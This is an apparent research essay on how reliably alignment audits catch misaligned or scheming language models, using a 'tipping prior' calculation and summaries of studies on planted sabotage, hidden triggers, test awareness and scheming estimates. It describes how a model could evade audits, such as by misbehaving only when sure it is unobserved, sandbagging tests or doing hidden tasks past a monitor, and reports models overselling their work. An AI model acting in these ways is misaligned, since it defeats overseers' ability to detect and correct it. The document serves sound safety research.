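Auditors' errors seem to overlap a good deal. The 12 sabotaged transcripts in the November study contained 33 separate acts of sabotage, each typically reviewed by four or five auditors. Auditors failed to identify an act, even partly, 74% of the time. If the acts had been equally hard to find and the auditors' failures independent, about eight or nine acts would have gone unidentified by any auditor. In fact, 16 did. In the three transcripts that the saboteur had rated hardest to audit, no human or AI auditor identified a single act.

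AI auditors found some acts that every human missed, and humans found one that every AI missed. Mixing the two helps, but 13 of the 33 acts were not fully diagnosed by any auditor. These counts are of individual acts of sabotage, not verdicts on whole transcripts, so they cannot be put directly into the formula. They do suggest that a second auditor of the same kind adds much less than the first.

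A second audit adds more evidence if it uses a different method from the first. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted faults in five models that appeared only when the model's instructions said that nobody would review its answers. They tried ten ways of prompting the faults out of these models and out of five sound ones. Faulty behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups, so a clean result from those prompts would have had a likelihood ratio of about one.

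Kane and colleagues took five pairs of models, each with one sound model and one that had a hidden fault, and trained them on blatant examples of the fault while allowing only a small part of each model to change. In every pair, the model that already had the fault picked it up faster. The method does not require finding the situation that triggers the fault, so it could catch models that every prompting test misses. But the auditor has to guess which fault to train on, and Kane and colleagues have not tested the method in a realistic audit. They also do not give a miss rate, because that would require a threshold for how large a gap between the two learning curves counts as a detection.

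### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these rates come from tests on faults that researchers planted. If natural misalignment is harder to find, the measured miss rate is too low, so the tipping prior calculated from it is too high. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

Natural faults may be harder to detect than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model briefly and intensively on one subject, which can leave obvious traces inside it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method. A tool that describes a model's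 internal activity identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. It did so only about 11% of the time when the quirk was worked into the model's ordinary later training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16% of the time when the model had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

The bias can also go the other way. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a fault often damages a model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published models by a gentler method, and an interpretability tool tended to get better at finding the planted rule in the models whose abilities recovered most. Damage of this kind would make an audit look worse than it is. Similarly, the benign models in Anthropic's blind audit misbehaved more than the company's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick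 out. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated agent would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with a released model.

These findings do not offset each other, because nobody knows which kind of planted model a misaligned frontier model would resemble. For that reason, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model. An auditor who has done so should publish a tipping prior for the hardest group to detect as well as one for the average across all groups, since the average depends on how many easy models the researchers built.

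Natural faults that audits missed would be better evidence, and some are known, such as the failures that led OpenAI to pause access to its model for long tasks. But nobody knows how many such faults remain unnoticed, so the known cases show that audits miss faults but not how often. Kane and colleagues partly address this problem by using faults that nobody had planted, such as one open model's habit of claiming to have run code that it had not run. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this habit, but an earlier large-scale search had found it. The training method distinguished the habit from two behaviours that the search had looked for and not found. A collection of such faults would make a more natural test set, though it would contain only faults that some method was able to find.

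### Models that recognise a test

Auditing a planted model that misbehaves whether or not it is being tested cannot show how an audit would perform on a model that behaves well only during tests. The second kind of model must be able to tell tests from real use, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Within each developer's family, the newest model was the best at telling them apart.

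Li and colleagues measured an ability that a model may not use unless asked. The evidence on whether test awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 result that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say that they are being tested. Both results can be true if awareness matters only for some models and some temptations, but an auditor can't assume that a new model is unaffected.

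A misaligned model may be able to pass an audit even if it can't always tell tests from real situations. If it guessed wrong one time in ten and misbehaved whenever it thought a situation was real, it would probably give itself away during a long audit. It could avoid this by misbehaving only when it was certain the situation was real, which Treutlein and colleagues name as a possible weakness of their own audit. Such a model would also miss many real opportunities to misbehave, so it might be less likely to cause harm even as the audit's chance of missing it approached 100%.

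Test awareness also limits how low the miss rate can go. If 10% of misaligned models recognise every test and behave well in it, the miss rate cannot fall below 10%, however many behavioural tests the audit includes. With a pass rate of 90%, the tipping prior in the main example then cannot rise above 8.3%. If none of the planted models in an experiment can recognise tests, the experiment cannot measure this limit, even if the audit catches 300 out of 300.

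Developers and government testers have mostly responded by making tests harder to recognise. OpenAI has built what it calls production evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute has built more realistic settings for its tests. Researchers have also trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method needs access to the model's internals, and in this one experiment the researchers had created the model's test awareness themselves.

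*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. For someone calculating a tipping prior, this is equivalent to having no audit from that evaluator, and in the main example the tipping prior without any audit is 1%. A clean report based on the same tests would have looked more reassuring, but it would not have justified a higher tipping prior without some estimate of how a misaligned model would have behaved in those tests.

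## When misalignment comes in several kinds

A single miss rate averages over every kind of misalignment a model might have. If an audit catches almost all of one kind and almost none of another, the average doesn't describe either one accurately. A tipping prior calculated from that average can then reassure a reader who worries mainly about the kind the audit misses.

For an audit, the most important difference is how widely the misalignment shows. *Pervasive* misalignment shows in most situations, so auditors who test enough of them will probably find it. *Context-dependent* misalignment shows only in some situations, which may be rare. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its risk reports but treats it as a spectrum, ranging from a model whose misaligned reasoning influences most of what it does to one that misbehaves only occasionally, in response to one particular prompt.

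### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Ordinary attempts to fix a misaligned model can leave it misaligned in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code may also begin to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Several remedies made such a model pass the usual test questions, but it often misbehaved again when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the harmful training data.

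In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's older GPT-4o model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, or when a user complained of boredom on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. An auditor who collected 100 answers to the road-trip question would probably have seen nothing wrong. With the fishing question, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 independent answers is about 1 in 9,000. The miss rate for this model therefore depends almost entirely on whether the auditor's questions mention fish.

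Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the instructions told it to format its answer as Python code. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the Python instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. At that rate, an auditor who guessed the right instruction but collected only 100 answers would see no misaligned ones about two times in three.

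The triggers can be hard to guess. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues told models to "adopt an unexpected character" while training them on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Some of those models later identified as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, if the prompt also asked for the answer format used in training.

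These were small experiments with deliberately harmful data, and they do not show how common such triggers are in frontier models. Some training choices also weakened the effect. For example, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment in response to the original inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. But Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with a more realistic training process, where safety training on conversations eliminated misalignment in conversational tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

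Misalignment may not require harmful training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on well-behaved examples about a subject could make models less aligned on that subject. After training on privacy examples, one small Llama model gave misaligned responses in 31.2% of privacy tests. Scores on broad alignment benchmarks did not change considerably.

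### Adding up the kinds

To allow for several kinds of misalignment, an auditor can give each its own prior, miss rate and harm probability. The kinds must not overlap, so a model with both should count only once, say as pervasive. With pervasive misalignment as kind 1 and context-dependent misalignment as kind 2, the probability of a clean result is

C = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)s

and the residual risk is

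residual risk = (p₁m₁ / C) × h₁ + (p₂m₂ / C) × h₂

Each term is the posterior for one kind multiplied by its harm probability. Further kinds add further terms.

Suppose both kinds are equally harmful, the acceptable posterior is 1% and the pass rate for aligned models is 90%, as in the main example. The audit misses 5% of pervasively misaligned models. It misses 90% of context-dependent ones, because a model whose trigger never comes up behaves like an aligned model and passes just as often. The tipping prior would be 15.4% if all misalignment were pervasive and 1%, the same as without an audit, if all of it were context-dependent.

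Now suppose that a fifth of the probability of misalignment belongs to the context-dependent kind. The average miss rate is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22

and the tipping prior is 4.0%. Averaging the two tipping priors instead would again overstate it, at 12.5%.

Suppose that of 10,000 models, 320 are pervasively misaligned, 80 are misaligned only in some contexts, and 9,600 are aligned. The audit passes 16 of the pervasively misaligned models, 72 of the context-dependent ones, and 8,640 of the aligned ones. About 1% of the passing models are misaligned, and 82% of those are the context-dependent kind, up from 20% of the misaligned models before the audit.

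| Context-dependent share before the audit | Average miss rate | Tipping prior | Context-dependent share after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 49% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.0% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 1% | 100% |

More tests of the same kind would therefore help very little. If 20% of misaligned models are context-dependent, an audit that caught every pervasively misaligned model would raise the tipping prior only from 4.0% to 4.8%. Halving the miss rate for context-dependent models, from 90% to 45%, would instead raise it to 6.5%.

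The auditor doesn't have to guess the shares. They can publish a separate tipping prior for each kind, calculated as if the other kind did not exist, and let readers combine them. Setting the residual risk equal to the tolerance and rearranging gives an exact rule for when deployment is acceptable:

p₁/p₁* + p₂/p₂* ≤ 1

If a reader's priors are 3% for pervasive misalignment and 0.5% for the context-dependent kind, the total is 3/15.4 + 0.5/1, or about 0.7. This is below 1, so the reader can accept deployment. If the context-dependent prior is 0.9% instead, the total is about 1.1 and the reader should refuse, even though the combined prior of 3.9% is below the 4.0% limit that the auditor would have published for a one-fifth context-dependent share.

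### How harmful is the kind that audits miss?

The rule also works when the kinds have different harm probabilities. The tolerance here is 0.1%, and pervasive misalignment has a harm probability of 10%. If the context-dependent kind has a harm probability of 2% instead of 10%, its own tipping prior rises from 1% to 5%, and the combined tipping prior for a one-fifth share rises from 4.0% to 10.9%. If its harm probability is 50%, its own tipping prior falls to 0.2% and the combined one to just under 1%.

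Anthropic argues that misalignment tends to be more dangerous when it appears in a wider range of situations. A pervasively misaligned model is more likely to be misaligned when its best opportunity to cause harm arises, and it can coordinate small actions over a long period. A model that misbehaves only when someone mentions fishing could do serious damage only if the subject came up while it had the necessary access, so it is reasonable to assign it a low probability of harm.

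That reasoning fails if the opportunity to misbehave is itself the trigger. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the relevant context could be the model being confident that nobody is testing it, or having enough leverage to gain a lot by misbehaving. Such a model could have the same hidden goal everywhere but act on it only when that was worthwhile. The audit would miss this model about as often as it would miss the fishing model, but this one would be much more dangerous.

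An auditor cannot determine from test behaviour which of these harm probabilities to use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that behave differently in tests than elsewhere because their training generalised badly from models that do so to serve different objectives. The two look the same within the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An auditor should probably treat strategic concealment as a third kind, with its own prior and a high harm probability, instead of averaging it with accidental triggers.

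### When the prior and the miss rate move together

So far, each reader has had a prior and accepted the auditor's miss rates. But reasons to expect a scheming model, one that deliberately hides its goals, are often also reasons to expect it to pass the audit. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) argues that the misaligned personas that have emerged in production models so far are the easy version of the problem, because people can readily verify that they are misaligned. A reader who expects the harder version to arrive soon should hold a higher prior and also doubt a miss rate measured on the easy version.

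Suppose an auditor reports a miss rate of 5% and a tipping prior of 15.4%. A reader has a prior of 12% because she expects schemers, and she thinks the audit would miss 60% of them. On her assumptions, the tipping prior is only 1.5%, far below her own prior, and a clean audit would leave her with a posterior of 8.3%. She should therefore refuse deployment, even though the auditor's miss rate would give her a posterior of 0.75% and lead her to accept it.

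The same problem can arise within one person's judgement. Suppose a board member gives an 80% chance to an optimistic view, in which 1% of models like this one are misaligned and the audit misses 5% of them. He gives a 20% chance to a pessimistic view, in which 20% are misaligned and the audit misses 90%. His overall prior is 4.8%. Averaging the miss rates in the same way understates the risk, giving a miss rate of 22% and a posterior of 1.2%.

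However, the miss rate concerns only misaligned models, and most of his probability of misalignment comes from the pessimistic view. The probability that the model is misaligned and passes is

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0364

Dividing this by his prior of 4.8% gives a miss rate of 76%, and his posterior is 4.1%. He thinks the audit is probably good, but it is likely to be bad in the cases where he needs it.

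People who doubt the value of an audit don't always assign a high prior to misalignment. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked whether a deceptive model would have produced the same findings in Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4. If it would, the clean result is almost worthless. Yet nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, mostly for reasons outside those tests. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research similarly wrote in a post that current assessments are not critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors". People with such low priors could support deployment without relying on the audit.

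Some evidence about the miss rate is useful whatever the prior. Anthropic gave several models a password and told them never to reveal it. An AI investigator then tried to extract it over long conversations, and no recent model reliably kept the secret. In another test, models had to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Even a reader who thinks schemers are common could conclude that a schemer in this generation of models would probably have given itself away.

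A schemer might also fail those tests on purpose so that its overseers underestimate it. Anthropic acknowledges this but thinks it unlikely, partly because scores on the hidden-task tests have changed plausibly between model generations. A reader who already expects schemers will find that less convincing. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, testers saw no spontaneous sabotage, but they could not rule out different behaviour outside the tests, because every model could recognise tests when asked to. How much that caveat matters depends largely on how likely the reader thinks scheming is.

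### A boundary instead of a single number

An auditor can let readers supply both disputed numbers by publishing a boundary, much as the two-way analysis of missing patients does in clinical trials. With an acceptable posterior of 1% and a pass rate of 90%, deployment is acceptable when

prior odds × miss rate ≤ (1/99) × 0.9 = 1/110

The table gives the posterior for different combinations. Those at or below 1% support deployment.

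| Prior | Miss rate of 5% | Miss rate of 30% | Miss rate of 60% | Miss rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.34% | 0.67% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.11% | 0.68% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.29% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 12% | 0.75% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 12% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 14.3% | 20% |

The reader with the 12% prior can find her own column instead of using the auditor's. A reader who is unsure of both the prior and the miss rate can mark every combination that seems plausible. If they all fall on one side of the boundary, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If they range from a 1% prior with a 5% miss rate to a 20% prior with a 90% miss rate, they cross the boundary, and the reader has to decide how much weight to give each combination.

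The drawback is that readers have to judge the audit as well as the prior, while the single threshold only required them to judge the prior. Many board members could not say whether an audit misses 30% or 60% of schemers. The table also still uses one pass rate and one harm probability. If some kinds of misalignment are more harmful than others, a reader needs a separate prior and miss rate for each kind.

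An auditor can keep some of the simplicity by solving for the highest acceptable miss rate at a given prior, as described earlier. A reader whose prior is 2% then only has to decide whether the audit would miss more than about 45% of the misaligned models they are worried about.

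## Comparing the threshold with the priors people hold

In the main example, a clean audit supports deployment only for people whose prior is 2.9% or lower. Researchers have published estimates above and below this threshold, but most concern AI systems more powerful than any model an auditor has examined, and some are answers to a different question.

### Estimates of scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. Scheming here means performing well in training in substantial part because this will help the model, or other AIs, gain power later. The figure applies only to a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans. Its developers must also have used standard methods, meaning pre-training on large amounts of data followed by human feedback on long and varied real-world tasks. Carlsmith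 worries that if good performance is a route to power, many goals would motivate it, whereas the reasons for performing well without scheming are much more specific. But training may keep changing a model's goals however well it behaves, so scheming might not protect them. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could reduce a model's performance and lead training to select against it.

In an essay from the same year, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton reached a far lower figure for AI powerful enough to transform society. The argument depends on the order in which a model acquires abilities. To deceive its trainers, a model needs a long-term goal of its own before training points it at the goal they intend. But pre-training on text teaches it what following directions and respecting ethical norms mean, without giving it long-term goals. When later training makes the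 model pursue goals, the easiest change is to point it at these concepts it already has. Wheaton excludes models that manipulate people only to earn reward, so a reader who counts those as misaligned needs a higher prior than the essay's.

The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, from November 2025, gives about a 15% chance of scheming for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Its author might have guessed 25% in 2022. Unlike Carlsmith's figure, the 15% allows for whatever countermeasures developers adopt. The author lowered the estimate partly because of DeepSeek's R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. R1 knew a lot about AI training and had room to plan, yet its reasoning in ordinary training showed no scheming. The author's explanation is that such models learn most of what they know from human text, and later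 training adds comparatively little. A commenter objected that an experimental OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how to please its graders. The author replied that those examples came from tests designed to tempt the model, and limited the claim to ordinary training.

At least one safety researcher has estimated the chance of scheming in models closer to those now in use. In 2026, the researcher tentatively recalled that in mid-2024 they would have given models as capable as Mythos Preview about a 2% chance of being schemers. The estimate in an unpublished draft from October 2024 was about 4% for a considerably more capable model trained in basically the same way.

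The table shows what would follow if a reader simply adopted each number as a prior in the main example.

| Prior | What the estimate concerns | Posterior after the clean audit | Highest miss rate that would allow deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Wheaton's upper limit) | AI that transforms society | 0.34% | 90% |
| 2% | Models as capable as Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 45% |
| 4% | A considerably more capable model | 1.4% | 22% |
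| 15% | The first AIs to speed up alignment research tenfold | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| 25% (Carlsmith) | Coherent, situationally aware models somewhat better than humans | 10% | 2.7% |

Only the first two rows fall below 2.9%. At 25%, the audit would have to catch more than 97% of schemers.

### Estimates that answer another question

Other widely quoted figures are probabilities of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range for an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question. Neither figure is a prior for misalignment, because people could cause a catastrophe with an obedient AI and a misaligned model might never cause one.

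The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a May and June 2026 survey about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. With rapid progress, the chance by 2100 was 10%. These numbers are closer to a residual risk than to a prior, because they already include the chance that something goes badly wrong after deployment. Dividing them by a harm probability would not turn them into priors, since they cover every AI system in the world and include misuse as well as misalignment.

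A broad definition of misalignment can raise the prior. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, argues that today's models are misaligned in a "mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. Under that definition, the prior would be close to 100%. But those habits rarely lead to catastrophe, so the harm probability would have to be much lower than 10%, and the 2.9% threshold would no longer apply.

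### From future systems to the model under audit

Carlsmith's 25% assumes that the model meets all of the conditions. A reader who is unsure of this can get a prior by multiplying the 25% by the chance that the model meets them, then adding the chance that it schemes without meeting them. Even if models outside the conditions never scheme, the prior reaches 2.9% once the reader gives the model about a 12% chance of meeting them. The strongest models of 2026 exceed most people at many tasks and often recognise tests, so a 12% chance is hard to rule out. Much of the audit's purpose is to find out whether these models also pursue coherent goals.

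Wheaton's low figure is also conditional, since it assumes that developers start with short tasks and teach the model what they want well before they train it on long ones. A developer who trained in a different order could not use the estimate.

The record of earlier models is a more direct basis for a prior. Suppose a developer had trained 32 models by similar methods and all had proved to be aligned. If every rate of misalignment had seemed equally probable beforehand, the next model would have a 1 in 34 chance of being misaligned, which equals the tipping prior in the main example. But nobody has proved that any frontier model is aligned. If years of use would have exposed only half of the misaligned models, a record of 32 models with no misalignment found would put the chance at about 5.9%. The calculation also assumes that the new model is like the earlier ones, although it is probably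 more capable and better at hiding misalignment.

Better records of misbehaviour would help. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses publicly available information to look for scheming outside the laboratory, because tests may provoke behaviour that does not occur in real use. A collection of incidents could show that a developer's methods sometimes produce schemers, but it could not by itself show how often, since some incidents go unnoticed and a single model may account for many of them.

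Two models with similar abilities can justify different priors if they were trained differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger separates three ways training might go wrong. Early in 2024, he estimated the probability that each would be a catastrophic problem at 5–10% for pre-training alone producing a misaligned model, 10–15% for reinforcement learning (training by reward) accidentally selecting a misaligned persona, and 20–25% for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks producing an agent that seeks power. By November 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5%, because much larger pre-trained models had still not become agents with goals of their own. He remained most worried about the third problem, which developers had hardly begun to test in practice.

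Those percentages concern AI development in general, so adding them up would not give a prior for one model. They do suggest questions to ask about that model, such as how it was trained. A model that spent months learning to run a simulated business for profit should get a higher prior than one that learned mostly from short conversations, even if both score the same on every capability test.

### Forecasts made before training

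A developer can also try to predict from the training data how a model will behave. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 predictions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and sabotage. The researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure, 20 times over. They counted a failure only if the model chose the bad option significantly more often than before training, and by more than it usually drifts after harmless training.

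In their best forecaster, an AI agent first samples the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. Another model then scores how strongly the data push towards each failure. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model showed it beforehand. The researchers fitted the formula to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets left out of the fitting. This resembles the position of an auditor who has to judge a new model from a record of older ones.

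Failures emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%. Given one case with a failure and one without, the forecaster assigned the failure case a higher probability 80% of the time. Seventeen leading AI models, asked directly, scored between 48% and 65% on this measure, where guessing would give 50%. The forecaster's mean squared error was 0.134. Someone who knew the overall rate and always answered 22% would have scored 0.173, so reading the data helped modestly.

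Chen and colleagues also showed three leading AI models how earlier, weaker models had turned out after training on the same data, which raised the leading models' success at ranking cases from 57–64% to 72–76%. Most of the gain came from seeing the first weaker model's results. Removing the failure's past frequency from the formula hurt its performance more than removing any other component.

The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of about five percentage points from the observed frequencies, compared with 11 or 12 for leading models asked directly. That is good for failures that emerge about a fifth of the time, but too coarse for a threshold of 2.9%, where an error of two points can change the verdict. The average also does not show how accurate the lowest forecasts were.

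The experiment covered only brief training on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Its results also depend on the models answering honestly. A schemer that recognised the questions as a test would choose the good option, and the benchmark would record no failure. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect training examples, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but a longer behavioural audit of one model showed no clear benefit. For now, a forecast like this can justify raising a prior when the data look bad, but it cannot justify a prior of 1% when the data look clean.

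### Keeping the audit out of the prior

A forecast made before training has the advantage that the audit cannot have influenced it. Most readers form their opinion later, often after seeing the clean result. Comparing an opinion formed after seeing that result with the tipping prior would count the audit twice.

A reader who has only a post-audit estimate can try to work backwards from it to a prior. If they now put the probability of misalignment at 2%, multiplying the odds by the audit's likelihood ratio of three gives a prior of about 5.8%, well above the threshold that 2% seemed to satisfy. But this recovers their real prior only if they updated on the report by the right amount. Someone who went from 10% to 2% after reading a reassuring report would also get 5.8%, and would not learn from the calculation that they had overreacted.

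The researcher's two estimates illustrate the problem. The 4% comes from a draft written in October 2024, so no test of Mythos Preview could have influenced it. The researcher wrote down the 2% from memory after Anthropic had published its findings about that model, and even an honest memory tends to drift towards what has happened since. The draft is therefore the safer guide to a prior for auditing Mythos Preview, although its 4% has to be lowered somewhat because it concerns a stronger model.

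A prior based on the record of earlier models can also overlap with the audit. If those models passed the same tests, their clean results are weaker evidence than they look, because a blind spot in the tests would have hidden misalignment in all of them. Readers also shouldn't lower their prior because the training data look harmless if the auditors already counted the same data towards their verdict. Auditors can prevent much of this overlap by listing the evidence that their miss rate and pass rate cover, so that readers can base their priors on everything else.

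### When the prior is a range

Many people would rather give a range for their prior, such as 1% to 4%, than a single number, and a range is often precise enough. In the main example, a reader whose range is 0.5% to 2% can accept deployment, and one whose range is 5% to 20% should refuse. The range from 1% to 4% includes the tipping prior, so for a reader who holds it, the clean audit does not settle whether to deploy.

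Theorists of imprecise probability, who represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one, have proposed several rules for such cases. We can compare them using the trade-off described earlier, in which deploying an aligned model gains one unit, deploying a misaligned one loses 99, and not deploying counts as zero. After the clean audit, this reader's posterior lies between 0.34% and 1.4%, so the expected value of deployment lies between a gain of 0.66 units and a loss of 0.37.

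A cautious reader can judge each option by the worst prior in the range, a rule known as gamma-maximin. Deployment's worst case is a loss of 0.37, compared with zero for refusing, so the reader refuses. Only the top of the range matters under this rule, so someone who believes "between 1% and 4%" must act like someone who is sure of 4%.

A reader who minimises the greatest possible regret makes the opposite choice and deploys. Refusing forfeits 0.66 if the right prior is 1%, while deploying loses only 0.37 if it is 4%. But extending the range even to 5% reverses the decision, because the possible loss from deploying rises to 0.72.

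A reader could also average over the range, but that produces the single number they had wanted to avoid, and they would have to say how their confidence is spread. If they spread it evenly from 1% to 5%, the average is 3.0% and they would refuse deployment. If they give equal weight to equal ratios, so that 1% to 2% counts as much as 2% to 4%, the average is 2.5% and they would accept it.

Some theorists would rule an option out only if another is better for every prior in the range. Here that rules out neither deployment nor refusal, so the reader withholds a verdict. Doing so probably reflects what the reader knows most honestly, but the company still has to act, and without a verdict it will tend to carry on as before. It would hold back a new model but keep running an identical one already in use. Anyone who adopts this rule needs to decide in advance what to do when there is no verdict.

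For a catastrophe that would fall mostly on outsiders, judging by the top of the reader's range of priors seems most defensible, as long as the reader has to justify where the top is. Otherwise anyone could block any model by widening their range. A reader whose range went up to 50% could accept only an audit that missed fewer than 1% of misaligned models. If the range stopped at 4%, cutting the audit's miss rate from 30% to 21% would be enough to bring the whole range below the threshold.

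### Can people answer the question?

All of this assumes that people have a prior, or at least a range, that stays roughly the same from day to day, which there is some reason to doubt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' forecasts change substantially with the framing of survey questions. It also notes that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so it is hard to tell whose probabilities to trust. The same is true of hidden misalignment, where the outcome might never become known.

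The gap between the AI researchers and the Harvard audience may be partly due to the researchers typing in a number while the audience chose from ranges. Most of the gap probably has other causes, since people who attend an event about AI risk are not typical and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. But the format could matter a good deal near 2.9%, which falls between the round numbers people tend to give.

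*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), unlike some other surveys, found no significant difference in median forecasts when the question was framed differently. It asked AI researchers and members of the public when AI would have experiences of its own, a property about as hard to verify as a secret goal. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave dates for fixed probabilities. Similar medians do not show that each person's answer is stable, and respondents on average described themselves as only somewhat confident.

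A defender of the tipping prior can reply that readers need only judge whether the probability is above or below about 3%, which for many people is plainly easier than giving a number. Someone who wavers between 15% and 25% can be sure that both are too high. The comparison helps much less at the bottom of the scale, where 1% and 4% both feel "unlikely" but lead to opposite decisions. There seems to be no direct test of whether people make this comparison more consistently than they state a number.

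Asking the question in that form can also distort the answer. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. A reader who first learns that the threshold is 2.9% may likewise settle on a prior close to it. This is another reason to record priors before anyone calculates the threshold.

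Comparing their prior with a familiar chance may help people who are still unsure. Since 2.9% is about 1 in 34, a board member can imagine drawing a ball from an urn that holds 33 white balls and one red. Setting aside the audit result, she can ask whether she would rather win a prize if the ball is red or if a perfect investigation finds that the model is misaligned. If she prefers to bet on misalignment, her prior is above the threshold and she should not approve deployment. If she cannot choose, her prior is close to 2.9% or her range includes it, and she needs a stronger audit or a rule for breaking the tie.

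## Reporting the threshold without misleading readers

A board member who has settled on a prior of 2% can't use a threshold of 2.9% alone to decide on deployment. She also needs to know which kind of misalignment the threshold concerns, how much risk it allows and how the auditor estimated the miss rate. In the main example, plausible answers to these questions could put the threshold anywhere from below 1% to above 10%.

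### What to publish

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point for reporting the threshold, although it covers a different kind of test. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. To meet one of these criteria in full, a developer must give the scores that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. Developers should also say what evidence would falsify their conclusions and describe any notable disagreements about the results. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are poor, and a well-documented tipping prior could likewise rest on a poor audit.

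The table shows what an auditor should publish with a tipping prior. The entries under "Basis" are invented, but they produce the numbers in the main example.

| Item | Main example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A hidden goal of sabotaging the developer's work | Audit plan |
| Clean result | The lead auditor puts the chance of such a goal below 50% after one full audit | Audit plan |
| Harm and period | An incident that kills more than 50 people within a year of deployment | Company risk policy |
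| Tolerance (t) | 0.1% | Board decision |
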